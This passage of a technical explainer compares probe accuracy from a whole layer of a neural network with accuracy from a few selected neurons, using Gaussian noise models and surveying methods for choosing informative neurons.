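# Whole-layer and few-neuron probe accuracy: when a property can be read from a layer but not from a handful of its neurons

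## The two measurements and the gap between them

A probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activity to predict a property of the network's input, such as the tense of a verb, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries at a given point in its processing, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes them as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. A probe usually receives all the numbers that make up one layer's activity, often several thousand. When it receives only the few most informative numbers, its accuracy often drops a long way. The size of that drop bears on the old question of whether artificial and biological networks hold a piece of information in a few identifiable units or in the joint activity of many.

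### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, has 28 layers, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In most probing work, a layer's activation vector is the value of this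 stream just after the block, for one token or averaged over several.

Leaving out attention and normalisation, the feed-forward step is

a = f(W_in h + b_in)

h_new = h + W_out a + b_out

Here *h* is the residual stream before the step, the matrices W and constants b are learned in training, and *f* is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The entries of *a* are the MLP neurons. A single MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

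Papers use the word "neuron" for both kinds of number. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use it for the entries of *a*. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) use it for the coordinates of the word vector output by the last layer of BERT, an early transformer. The difference matters because *f* treats each MLP neuron separately, which is some reason to expect single MLP neurons to stand for something. There is no such reason for the coordinates of the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. In practice, the coordinates are less arbitrary than that argument implies. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively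 attribute this to the training algorithm. "Neuron" is still a convenient word for one coordinate of either vector, but a result about one kind may not hold for the other.

### The whole-layer probe

The commonest probe is logistic regression. For a property that is either present or absent, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *h* is now whichever activation vector the researcher has chosen, *w* holds one weight for each coordinate, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts *w* and *b* on labelled examples and leaves the network itself untouched. The probe's accuracy is the share of new examples it classifies correctly, counting any *p* above one half as "present". A whole-layer probe may use every coordinate. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the single-layer probe of Wu and Wei has 3,584 weights.

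The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They explained that a probe's accuracy reflects how easily a simple classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer holds. When each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone, no layer can hold information about the input that the previous one lacked, yet probe accuracy rose with depth in their image classifiers. They illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the same information, but a person needs the picture to recognize the danger. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't rule out that the layer contains the information in a form the probe cannot use.

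### Accuracy by depth, and two meanings of "top"

Training a separate probe at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio recorded a probe error of 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and the error rarely rose from one layer to the next. But their probes predicted the same classes that the network was trained to output, so training directly optimized the last layer to be separable by a linear classifier.

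A language model learns to predict the next token, and accuracy on other properties often peaks before the final layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that in nearly every task of a large text-embedding benchmark some intermediate layer beat the final one, often a layer near the middle. Larger and newer models show the same pattern. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran over 54,000 probe evaluations on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. The best depth was around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone. They scored each layer by selectivity, which is performance on the real labels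 minus performance on shuffled ones, and the final layer never scored highest.

"Peak" can overstate how sharp these curves are. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes for whether a mathematics problem is solvable do best at layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, then level off or get slightly worse. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter model in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) have a balanced accuracy of 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stay between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so many layers are nearly as good as the best one. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes for the number of tokens a model has yet to write improve mostly through the middle third of the network and then level off. A single peak layer is a poor summary of curves like these. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) also reports the first layer to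 reach 60% accuracy and the fraction of layers that do.

How probe accuracy changes with depth depends on the property as much as on the model. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form and its grammatical inflection. Accuracy for dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and then declined, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 almost everywhere. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores on several kinds of semantic task that rise towards the middle layers, dip, and recover near the output. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, built models that alternate ordinary attention with more efficient kinds, and planted a fact far back in the text. Accuracy for that fact,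 probed at the last token of the question, rose in steps, almost only at the middle layers with ordinary attention. Those layers carry the fact forward to that token, so the vector at a single token, unlike the network as a whole, can gain information with depth.

The phrase "top layers" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the layers with the highest probe accuracy, more clearly called the "best layers", or the layers nearest the output, the "final layers". These are the same layers in ResNet-50 but often different ones in language models, though the difference in accuracy can be small. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares the middle and last layers of six models, using probes for whether a request needs an external tool. The middle layer is more accurate in four of the six, by about one point in three of them and by 5.5 points in Qwen3-4B (86.0% against 80.5%). Probing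 only the last layer of Qwen3-4B would therefore understate how accurately a whole-layer probe can read this property from the model.

A layer's probe accuracy also depends on which vector inside the block the probe receives, so the layer number alone doesn't fully describe the measurement. In the nine language models of Odonnat and colleagues, moving the probe from the end of the network to the residual stream at 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. At the same depth, probing the normalised copy of the stream that feeds the MLP gave gains of 2.0 to 3.5 points over the same baseline. In their vision models, the MLP neurons were the best place to probe in 64.8% of 270 model-dataset combinations, most often at the final layer.

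### The k-neuron probe, the accuracy gap and the retained share

The second measurement uses the same formula but allows at most *k* of the weights in *w* to be nonzero, so the probe uses at most *k* neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call this a *k*-sparse probe. With *k* = 1, the probe applies a threshold to a single neuron's activation, and with *k* = 10, it applies one to a weighted sum of up to ten.

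To train a probe on only a few neurons, researchers must first choose which ones to keep, a step the whole-layer probe doesn't need. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose ten neurons out of 3,584, which is too many to try. Researchers instead rank the neurons by some measure of informativeness, or use a more sophisticated search, and then train a new probe on the ones they keep.

Write A_layer for the accuracy of the whole-layer probe and A_k for that of the *k*-neuron probe, both at the same layer and on the same test examples. Two figures then compare them:

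accuracy gap = A_layer − A_k

retained share = (A_k − chance) / (A_layer − chance)

Suppose the two answers are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A probe on the whole layer reaches 92% and a probe on its ten best neurons reaches 68%, a gap of 24 points. The whole-layer probe is 42 points above chance and the ten-neuron probe is 18 points above it, so the retained share is 18/42, or 43%.

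Subtracting chance matters because when one answer is more common than the others, a classifier that always gives that answer already scores well. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe for Latin grammar averaged slightly over 65%, but always choosing the most common value also averages 65%. With a 65% baseline, the example above still has a gap of 24 points, but the ten neurons are only 3 points above chance out of a possible 27, a retained share of 11%. The retained share is unreliable when the whole layer barely beats chance, because dividing by such a small number turns a point or two of noise into a large swing.

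A *k*-neuron probe is a whole-layer probe with all but *k* of its weights fixed at zero, so it cannot fit the training examples better than the best whole-layer probe. It sometimes does better on new examples, because the whole-layer probe has thousands of weights and can overfit the training set. The gap can therefore be near zero or even negative without anything unusual in the network.

Some papers use similar names for other quantities. The "localisation gap" in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares a probe retrained on a small set of neurons with the original full probe when all neurons outside that set are replaced by their average values. Li and Subramani's "linear separability gap" is the advantage of a nonlinear classifier over a linear one. Some studies also use measures other than accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues mainly use F1, a score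 that combines missed cases and false alarms, and Wu and Wei use a measure of how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones. A difference of 0.2 on either scale is therefore not equivalent to a 20-point gap in accuracy.

### Whether a property is there, and how it is laid out

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues distinguish extrinsic probing, which tests whether a property can be predicted from a representation, from intrinsic probing, which also examines how the representation encodes the property and, in particular, which neurons are involved. Whole-layer accuracy is an extrinsic measurement, while the accuracy gap and the retained share are attempts at intrinsic ones. In their study of grammatical properties in 36 languages, about 35 of BERT's 768 output coordinates were enough on average, and adding more helped little. For fastText, an older method that gives each word one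 fixed vector, about ten were enough. Two BERT coordinates largely separated English past from present tense.

If a property is localised, a few neurons carry it, so a probe with small *k* should do nearly as well as one with the whole layer. A distributed property involves many neurons, but it may be either thinly spread, with each neuron only weakly informative, or redundant, with many neurons that are each enough on their own. Only a thinly spread property produces a large gap, because a redundant one can be read from a few neurons, just as a localised one can. A neuron can also help represent several properties at once, since networks can represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

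*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to a technique for decoding brain scans, and neuroscientists have argued over the same alternatives for decades. Gurnee and colleagues draw the parallel with three kinds of neural coding. In local coding a single neuron responds to one specific thing, in sparse coding a small subset of neurons encodes it, and in population coding the responses of a whole region matter. The popular example of local coding is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Units recorded in the human medial temporal lobe come close to this. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, they responded on average to only 1–3% of the pictures shown, and their firing revealed which person was in a picture but generally not which picture of that person. But Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, whose team found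 the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, does not regard them as grandmother cells in the original sense, according to *The Value of Failure in Science*. On the sparse-coding reading, a small assembly of such neurons stands for each concept.

In neuroscience, "sparse" usually means that few neurons are active at any moment, as defined in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, whereas a *k*-sparse probe is one whose classifier uses few neurons, however often they fire. The closer biological counterpart of a high retained share is a finding, quoted from a review in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, that a small, highly informative subset of neurons is enough to carry essentially all the information in the whole recorded population. The paper uses this finding to argue against distributed codes, but the finding doesn't rule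 out that the remaining neurons carry the same information.

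## How many weak neurons make an accurate layer

A probe can read a property almost perfectly from a layer in which no single neuron predicts it much better than a coin toss. A simple statistical model can explain this. Suppose the property is either present or absent, with equal probability. A neuron's activation varies even among inputs of the same class, because those inputs differ in many other ways. This variation counts as noise in the model, although the same input always produces the same activations. The model assumes that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with the same spread and the same correlations between neurons in both classes.

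### Independent neurons

Measure each neuron in units of its own noise, so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and let *d_i* be the distance between neuron *i*'s average activations in the two classes. The best probe on that neuron alone puts its threshold halfway between the averages. It makes an error when the noise pushes an activation more than *d_i*/2 in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is

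A = Φ(d_i / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

A probe on *k* neurons forms a weighted sum of their activations. The class averages of that sum lie Σ w_i d_i apart. If the noise in each neuron is independent of the noise in the others, the noise in the sum has standard deviation √(Σ w_i²). The ratio of the two is largest when each weight is proportional to the neuron's own *d_i*, and its largest value is

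D = √(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_k²), with accuracy A_k = Φ(D / 2)

The squares add, so each neuron contributes its own *d_i*² whatever the others do.

If every neuron has a separation of 0.2, the two bell curves almost coincide, and one neuron gives an accuracy of 54%. Ten neurons give 62%, a hundred give 84%, and 768, the width of the BERT vectors that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed, give 99.7%. For *k* = 10, the accuracy gap is 37 points and the retained share is 25%, even though all the neurons are equally informative.

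Summing n neurons that carry the same signal multiplies the signal by n but independent noise by only √n, because the noise partly cancels. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, illustrate this with two variables that look interchangeable. Each separates the classes by two standard deviations, which gives 84% accuracy. Their sum separates the classes by 2√2 standard deviations, which gives 92%. Two neurons that carry the same signal are therefore not redundant if their noise differs.

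Accuracy is a poor measure of this accumulation. The margin above 50% grows roughly with the square root of *k* near chance, from 4 points with one neuron to 12 with ten, but hardly grows near 100%. In the example, ten neurons out of 768 supply 1.3% of the layer's *D*² but a quarter of its accuracy above chance. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, found the same problem in recordings from mouse visual cortex. When they shuffled trials separately for each neuron to remove shared noise, a measure closely related to *D*² grew linearly with the number of neurons. Accuracy levelled off with or without the shuffling, so the difference between shuffled and unshuffled data was hard to see from accuracy alone.

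### When neurons share noise

Neurons in one layer respond to the same text, so much of their noise is likely to be shared. Let *d* now be the list of separations and *S* the noise covariance matrix, whose entries are simply correlations when each neuron's noise has standard deviation 1. The best weights are S⁻¹d, and

D² = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Fan, Feng and Tong (2010), in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, give the general result, written with half the distance between the class averages. For a subset of neurons, one keeps only their entries in *d* and their rows and columns in *S*. For two neurons whose noise has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

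D² = (d_1² + d_2² − 2ρ d_1 d_2) / (1 − ρ²)

The two variables in Guyon and Elisseeff's earlier example are each 84% accurate alone, and together they reach 92% if their noise is uncorrelated. If the noise has a correlation of −0.5, they reach 97.7%, because it partly cancels when the probe adds the variables. As the correlation approaches +1, their combined accuracy falls back to 84%. The accuracies of individual neurons therefore don't determine the accuracy of a group, even when all its neurons are equally accurate.

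A neuron that is useless alone can be necessary in a group. Suppose neuron 1 carries a signal of +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and neuron 2 carries only that same noise.

- Neuron 1 alone has a separation of 2/3, so its accuracy is Φ(1/3), or 63%.
- Neuron 2 alone has a separation of zero, so its accuracy is 50%.
- Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is exactly the signal, so together they give 100%.

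The construction comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where the shared noise might be a heartbeat that two sensors both pick up. In their second example, the noise in the two channels is correlated but not identical, and the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the channel with no signal as on the one that carries the signal. By the formula above, accuracy rises from 93% with the informative channel alone to 99% with both.

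The noise cancels well only if it is nearly the same in both neurons. In the two-neuron example, if the neurons' noise has a correlation of 0.99 instead of being identical, the pair still reaches 99% accuracy, but at a correlation of 0.9 it reaches only 78%.

A probe can also cancel the noise by combining many neurons that each match it only loosely. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Only ten differed between the classes, each by one standard deviation. The best possible classifier is 75% accurate on those ten and 98.7% accurate on all 1,000, because it can use the other 990 to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Their method, trained on 300 examples per class, had a median accuracy of 98.0%. A version that first discarded variables with no significant class difference when tested individually had a median accuracy of 74.2%.

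In the simulation, only one variable in a hundred carries signal, yet restricting the classifier to those variables lowers its accuracy by 24 points. By the same formula, the best ten-variable subset reaches 88%. It contains only five or six of the ten variables that carry signal, and its other members are useless alone. So even with the ideal choice of neurons, part of a gap can come from leaving out neurons that cancel noise, with no further signal elsewhere in the layer.

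This problem arises because a probe predicts the property from the units' activity. *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* (Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse and models each unit's activity from the grammatical features of a sentence. In such a model, a unit that only cancels noise would show no relation to the feature.

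### Copies and near-copies

The opposite extreme is a layer in which every neuron copies the same signal with the same noise. If one neuron has a separation of 4, a probe on it is 97.7% accurate, and so is a probe on any ten neurons or on the whole layer, because adding copies doesn't reduce the noise relative to the signal. (The matrix *S* then has no inverse, but one can compute *D* from a single neuron.) Guyon and Elisseeff reserve the term "truly redundant" for perfectly correlated variables like these.

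Between independent neurons and exact copies, a little shared noise goes a long way. If *k* neurons all have the separation *d* and every pair has the noise correlation ρ, then

D² = k d² / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

and however many neurons one adds, *D*² never exceeds d²/ρ. Go back to the 768 neurons with a separation of 0.2 and let each pair have a noise correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any one pair. Ten neurons still give 62%, as before. The whole layer drops from 99.7% to 83%, and can't pass 84% at any width. The gap shrinks from 37 points to 21, and the retained share rises from 25% to 36%, although no neuron has become more or less informative. Two layers can therefore differ in their gap only because they differ in how much noise their neurons share.

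Kafashan and colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to their recordings of 273 to 386 neurons at a time. They extrapolated the curve and predicted that tens of thousands of the brain area's hundreds of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of its information about the direction in which a pattern moved. Most neurons carried some information, but much of it overlapped with what other neurons carried.

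In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) dispute this kind of extrapolation. They point out that a levelling curve can fit a limited sample well even when the information keeps growing. In other recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons from each of five mice, they inferred that information grows more slowly as neurons are added but has no ceiling. In the mouse they describe in most detail, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. Someone probing a language model can measure the whole layer's total without extrapolating. But the dispute is a reason not to infer that total from the first few dozen neurons, even if their curve seems to flatten.

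### Rotating the layer

The number of neurons a probe needs also depends on the axes used to measure activity. If one neuron in a layer of 1,024 has a separation of 4, the rest have none, and all have independent noise of equal strength, a probe on that neuron alone reaches 97.7% accuracy, the same as a probe on the whole layer. A random rotation of the activation vectors preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but it makes each new neuron a mixture of all the old ones.

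Rotating the whole-layer probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same weighted sum for every input, so *D* is still 4 and accuracy is still 97.7%. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so it also stays independent across neurons. But the separation of 4 now lies along a random direction, and each neuron's share of it is small, typically about 4/√1,024, or 0.125.

Ten neurons picked at random hold on average 10/1,024 of *D*², so their joint separation is about 0.40 and their accuracy about 58%. The neurons' shares of *D*² are unequal, and the ten best hold about 8% of it, which gives a separation of about 1.15 and an accuracy of about 72%. Reaching 90% would take roughly the 90 best neurons, or 420 random ones. The gap for *k* = 10 has grown from zero to about 26 points, while the accuracy of a whole-layer probe has not changed.

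The table sets this layer beside three others of the same width and the same whole-layer accuracy.

| How the layer holds the property | Best neuron | Ten best | Ten random | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one neuron | 97.7% | 97.7% | usually 50% | 97.7% |
| As the same signal and noise in every neuron | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| In one neuron, then randomly rotated | 58–59% | about 72% | about 58% | 97.7% |
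| Evenly over all neurons, independent noise | 52% | 58% | 58% | 97.7% |

The accuracy gap between the whole layer and its ten best neurons is zero in both of the first two rows. Probing ten random neurons instead distinguishes the two rows, because a random draw of ten misses a single informative neuron about 99 times in 100.

Rotation can also concentrate information on one axis. The two variables of Guyon and Elisseeff each give 84%, but after a rotation of 45 degrees one new axis gives the full 92% and the other gives 50%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rotation to two features that each start on their own neuron. Afterwards both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. A neuron that responds to several properties is therefore not proof of superposition.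 Whether training lines features up with neurons is a separate, empirical question.

### Why a gap on its own says little

A subset of neurons can't hold more information about a property than the whole layer, however the neurons interact. A *k*-neuron probe is a whole-layer probe that ignores the other neurons, so the best whole-layer probe is at least as accurate. This holds for any family of probes that can ignore inputs, including nonlinear ones, and doesn't depend on Gaussian noise.

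For the Gaussian model, Moosavi and colleagues give the exact gain from one more neuron. In the notation used here,

D²_new = D²_old + (d_new − e)² / v

Here *d_new* is the new neuron's own separation, *e* is the separation we would predict for it from the old neurons' separations and the noise it shares with them, and *v* is the part of its noise variance that the old neurons can't predict. If the new neuron's noise is independent, *e* is zero, *v* is 1 and the neuron adds its own *d*². A noise canceller has no separation of its own, but its shared noise makes *e* nonzero, so it also adds information. The gain is zero only when *d_new* equals *e*.

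In a trained network, adding a neuron to a probe would leave its best possible accuracy exactly the same only by coincidence, unless that neuron is unrelated to both the property and the noise in the other neurons. With unlimited data and perfect measurement, a probe on the whole layer would therefore be at least slightly more accurate than a probe on *k* neurons for nearly every layer, property and small *k*, so the finding that a whole layer beats ten neurons is close to a mathematical necessity.

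With limited data, a probe on a few neurons can be more accurate than one on the whole layer. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) proves that even a simple classifier can perform as poorly as guessing when it must estimate class averages for too many features. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues allowed for such overfitting by assigning each set of neurons the highest accuracy of any of its subsets, so their accuracy curves could never fall as they added neurons.

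The size of the gap is more informative than its existence, particularly after accuracy is converted to *D*². In the earlier example, the layer has 92% accuracy and its ten best neurons reach 68%, so the retained share is 43%. Under the Gaussian model, however, the layer has a *D*² of about 7.9 and the ten neurons have about 0.9, or 11% of the total. Matching the layer would take about 90 independent neurons of the same average quality. If the ten neurons instead reached 75% and the layer 99%, the gap would still be 24 points, but the ten neurons would hold about 8% of *D*², and matching the layer would take about 120 such neurons.

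The curve of accuracy against *k*, the number of neurons probed, is more informative than the gap at a single *k*. If accuracy reaches the whole layer's level within a few neurons, this suggests that the property is concentrated in those neurons or copied across many. A slow climb suggests that the information is spread thinly, or that small probes lack the neurons that cancel noise in the others. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues traced such curves for grammatical properties, measuring the share of a property's uncertainty that the chosen coordinates remove. With two coordinates, fastText averaged 0.306, around twice the figure for BERT. With fifty, the difference was only 0.053, so how different the two models look depends on *k*.

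They also found that accuracy on the full vector was little or no better than on the fifty best coordinates. This is hard to reconcile with an even, thin spread. In the 768-neuron example with independent noise, fifty neurons give only 76% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the whole layer. A random rotation is harder to rule out, because the fifty best neurons of a randomly rotated layer with the same *D* would give between 94% and 95%.

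These conversions depend on the Gaussian assumption. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, whose own probe uses Gaussian distributions, acknowledged that real word vectors are unlikely to follow them. A linear probe can also miss information that neurons carry only jointly. Guyon and Elisseeff describe two variables, each near 0 or 1, where the class depends on whether the two match. Neither variable alone helps predict the class, and no straight line separates the classes, but a curved boundary does. This can't happen in the Gaussian model with equal noise in both classes, because *D* is zero whenever every separation is zero. If a real layer encoded a property this way, linear probes would show no gap between the whole layer and a few neurons, because both probes would do badly.

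## How the most informative neurons are chosen

The calculations so far compared a layer with its ten best neurons as if those neurons were already known. In a real network, a researcher has to search for them, and no practical method is sure to find them. Each method tends to miss particular kinds of neuron.

### The best *k* of *d* neurons

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem. Among all sets *C* of at most *k* neurons, find the one that maximises

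Σ log p_C(correct label | activations of the neurons in C)

The sum runs over labelled examples held back from training, and p_C is the probability given by a probe that uses only the neurons in *C*. One could also maximise accuracy. For *k* = 1, a computer can try every neuron, and for *k* = 2 it can try all 294,528 pairs in a BERT vector, but larger sets soon become too numerous to try them all. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

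Choosing the neurons that are most accurate alone can miss the best set, even when there are only three to choose from. In the earlier example, neurons 1 and 2 are 63% and 50% accurate alone but 100% accurate together, because neuron 2 cancels the noise in neuron 1. Suppose a third neuron is 80% accurate alone and has independent noise. Neuron 3 is then the best single neuron, but the best pair is neurons 1 and 2. Neurons 1 and 3, the two most accurate alone, reach only 82% together. No single ranking of the three neurons therefore gives the best set for both *k* = 1 and *k* = 2.

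Any reported *k*-neuron score comes from one set of neurons and one probe. Another set or probe might do better, so the score is a lower bound, up to sampling error, on the best accuracy possible with *k* neurons. This holds only if the researcher chooses the neurons without using the test examples. Otherwise the score may be inflated, because the highest of thousands of noisy scores is partly due to luck.

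A poor search therefore makes the gap look larger than it is. In the earlier example, the whole layer reaches 92% accuracy and the ten neurons chosen as best reach 68%. If a better search found ten neurons that reach 75%, the gap would shrink from 24 points to 17 and the retained share would rise from 43% to 60%, with no change in the network.

### Scoring neurons one at a time

The fastest methods give each neuron a score of its own and keep the *k* highest. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, introduced one that they call Probeless, because it requires no classifier. The score of neuron *i* is

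r_i = Σ |q_i(z) − q_i(z′)|

where q_i(z) is the neuron's average activation over words with the value *z*, such as past tense, and the sum runs over pairs of values. With two classes, it is the distance between the class averages.

This distance doesn't account for how much a neuron's activations vary within each class. If one neuron's activations are all ten times larger than another's, its score is ten times higher, although it separates the classes no better. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the F-statistic, which corrects for this by comparing the variation between classes with the variation within them, and mutual information, which estimates how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Mutual information can detect a neuron whose activation is very high or very low for one class and intermediate for the other, even if the two averages are equal.

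None of these scores measures how neurons work together. In the three-neuron example, they rank neuron 2 last, so for *k* = 2 they select neurons 3 and 1 and reach 82% accuracy instead of 100%. They can also select neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons are exact copies with a separation of 1, and a third has a separation of 0.8 and independent noise. The copies score highest and together give 69% accuracy, while one copy and the third neuron would give 74%.

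### Ranking by a probe's weights

A probe trained on the whole layer does take account of how neurons work together, and the size of each weight offers a ready-made ranking. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used this method on recurrent networks for translation and language modelling. Their probe is a logistic regression trained to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(correct label | activations) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

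The first term measures how badly the probe fits the labels. The λ₁ term, the L1 or "lasso" penalty, pushes many weights to exactly zero and tends to keep only one neuron from a correlated group. The λ₂ term, the L2 or "ridge" penalty, spreads weight across such a group. The combination is called the elastic net. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because they expected to find both specialised neurons and groups of neurons that share a property.

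The ranking then takes three steps:

1. For each label, such as "noun", sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
2. Take the top neurons that together make up a small percentage of that label's total weight, and pool them across labels.
3. Raise the percentage little by little, adding new neurons to the end of the list as they appear.

Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this procedure gives every label an equal share of the places in each part of the list. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, each label gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. They instead ranked neurons by average absolute weight across labels, which worked better in early tests.

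The strength of the penalties affects the ranking, and Dalvi and colleagues set it by hand. For English parts of speech they chose 0.00001 for both, which lowered the probe's accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated the choice by maximising

S = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_none − A_λ)

Here A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top or bottom 20% of neurons and sets the others to zero. A_none and A_λ are its accuracies on all neurons, without and with penalties respectively. The first bracket increases with the difference in accuracy between top and bottom neurons, so the search tends to select penalties that make the property look concentrated. Durrani and colleagues then retrained a probe on the top neurons, adding 1% of the network at a time, until it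 nearly matched the accuracy of a probe trained on all neurons.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that ranking neurons by weight is unreliable, because weights depend on the scale of the activations, the correlations between neurons and the penalties. A neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have the same effect, unless the researcher first rescales all neurons to the same spread. If ten neurons are exact copies, the L2 penalty gives each a tenth of the weight that one would receive alone, so a much less informative neuron can outrank them all.

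The weights are also optimized for the whole layer, and the best weights for only *k* neurons can be different. In the three-neuron example, the ideal probe splits essentially all its weight equally between neurons 1 and 2. Ranking by weight therefore selects the perfect pair for *k* = 2, but for *k* = 1 it selects a neuron with 63% or 50% accuracy instead of the one with 80%. A neuron that cancels noise in other neurons can rank high and still be useless when those neurons aren't selected.

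### Lasso selection followed by refitting

Another way to choose the set is to train a probe with a strong L1 penalty, keep the neurons whose weights are not zero, and train a second probe on those neurons alone. Retraining matters because the L1 penalty shrinks the weights of the kept neurons as well as setting the others to zero.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* selects neurons this way to distinguish human-written from AI-written text. Its neurons are the 9,216 residual-stream coordinates from all 12 layers, rescaled to the same spread. The number of neurons kept, *k*, depends on the amount of data as well as the penalty strength, because the fit term grows with every example while the penalty stays the same. For texts by GPT-4, one penalty strength kept 9 neurons on average with 1,000 examples and 80 with 7,500. Two labs using the same penalty on datasets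 of different sizes would therefore report different values of *k* for the same network.

The choice of neurons was also unstable in small samples. The sets selected from different random draws of 1,000 examples overlapped by 43% (the neurons in both sets as a share of those in either), and those from draws of 7,500 overlapped by 75%. Some of that increase arose because the larger draws came from a pool of only 10,000 examples and so shared most of their texts. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, small differences in the sample can determine which one the lasso keeps.

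The same study compares the lasso with scoring each neuron on its own by AUC, the probability that a random example of one class has a higher activation than a random example of the other. The lasso's set and the set of neurons with a strong AUC overlapped by only 5–19%. The study tested each set by replacing every neuron outside it with that neuron's average and running a fixed probe trained on all neurons. For four of the six text generators, the probe's accuracy fell by at most 0.11 points with the lasso's 58–74 neurons, and by 0.5 to 6.9 points with the 238–784 neurons with a strong AUC. For one generator, the AUC set was smaller than the lasso's (38 neurons against 72) and lost less accuracy (0.3 points against 1.1). Most of these results fit the idea that scoring neurons individually selects near-duplicates and misses neurons that are useful in combination with others. But the fixed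 probe is itself a penalised logistic regression, so the test may favour neurons that a similar probe selected.

### Adding neurons one by one

Greedy selection starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever neuron improves the probe most. Unlike ranking neurons by their individual scores, it avoids adding an exact copy of a neuron already in the set, because the copy wouldn't improve the probe. However, it takes a lot of compute, since choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way means training more than 37,000 probes for a single property.

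Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the retraining with a Gaussian probe. For each value *v* of a property, it models the activation vectors as a multivariate bell curve with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v. The probability of *v* given the activations of a set *C* is then

p(v | h_C) = p(v) N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C) / Σ_v′ p(v′) N(h_C; μ_v′,C, Σ_v′,C)

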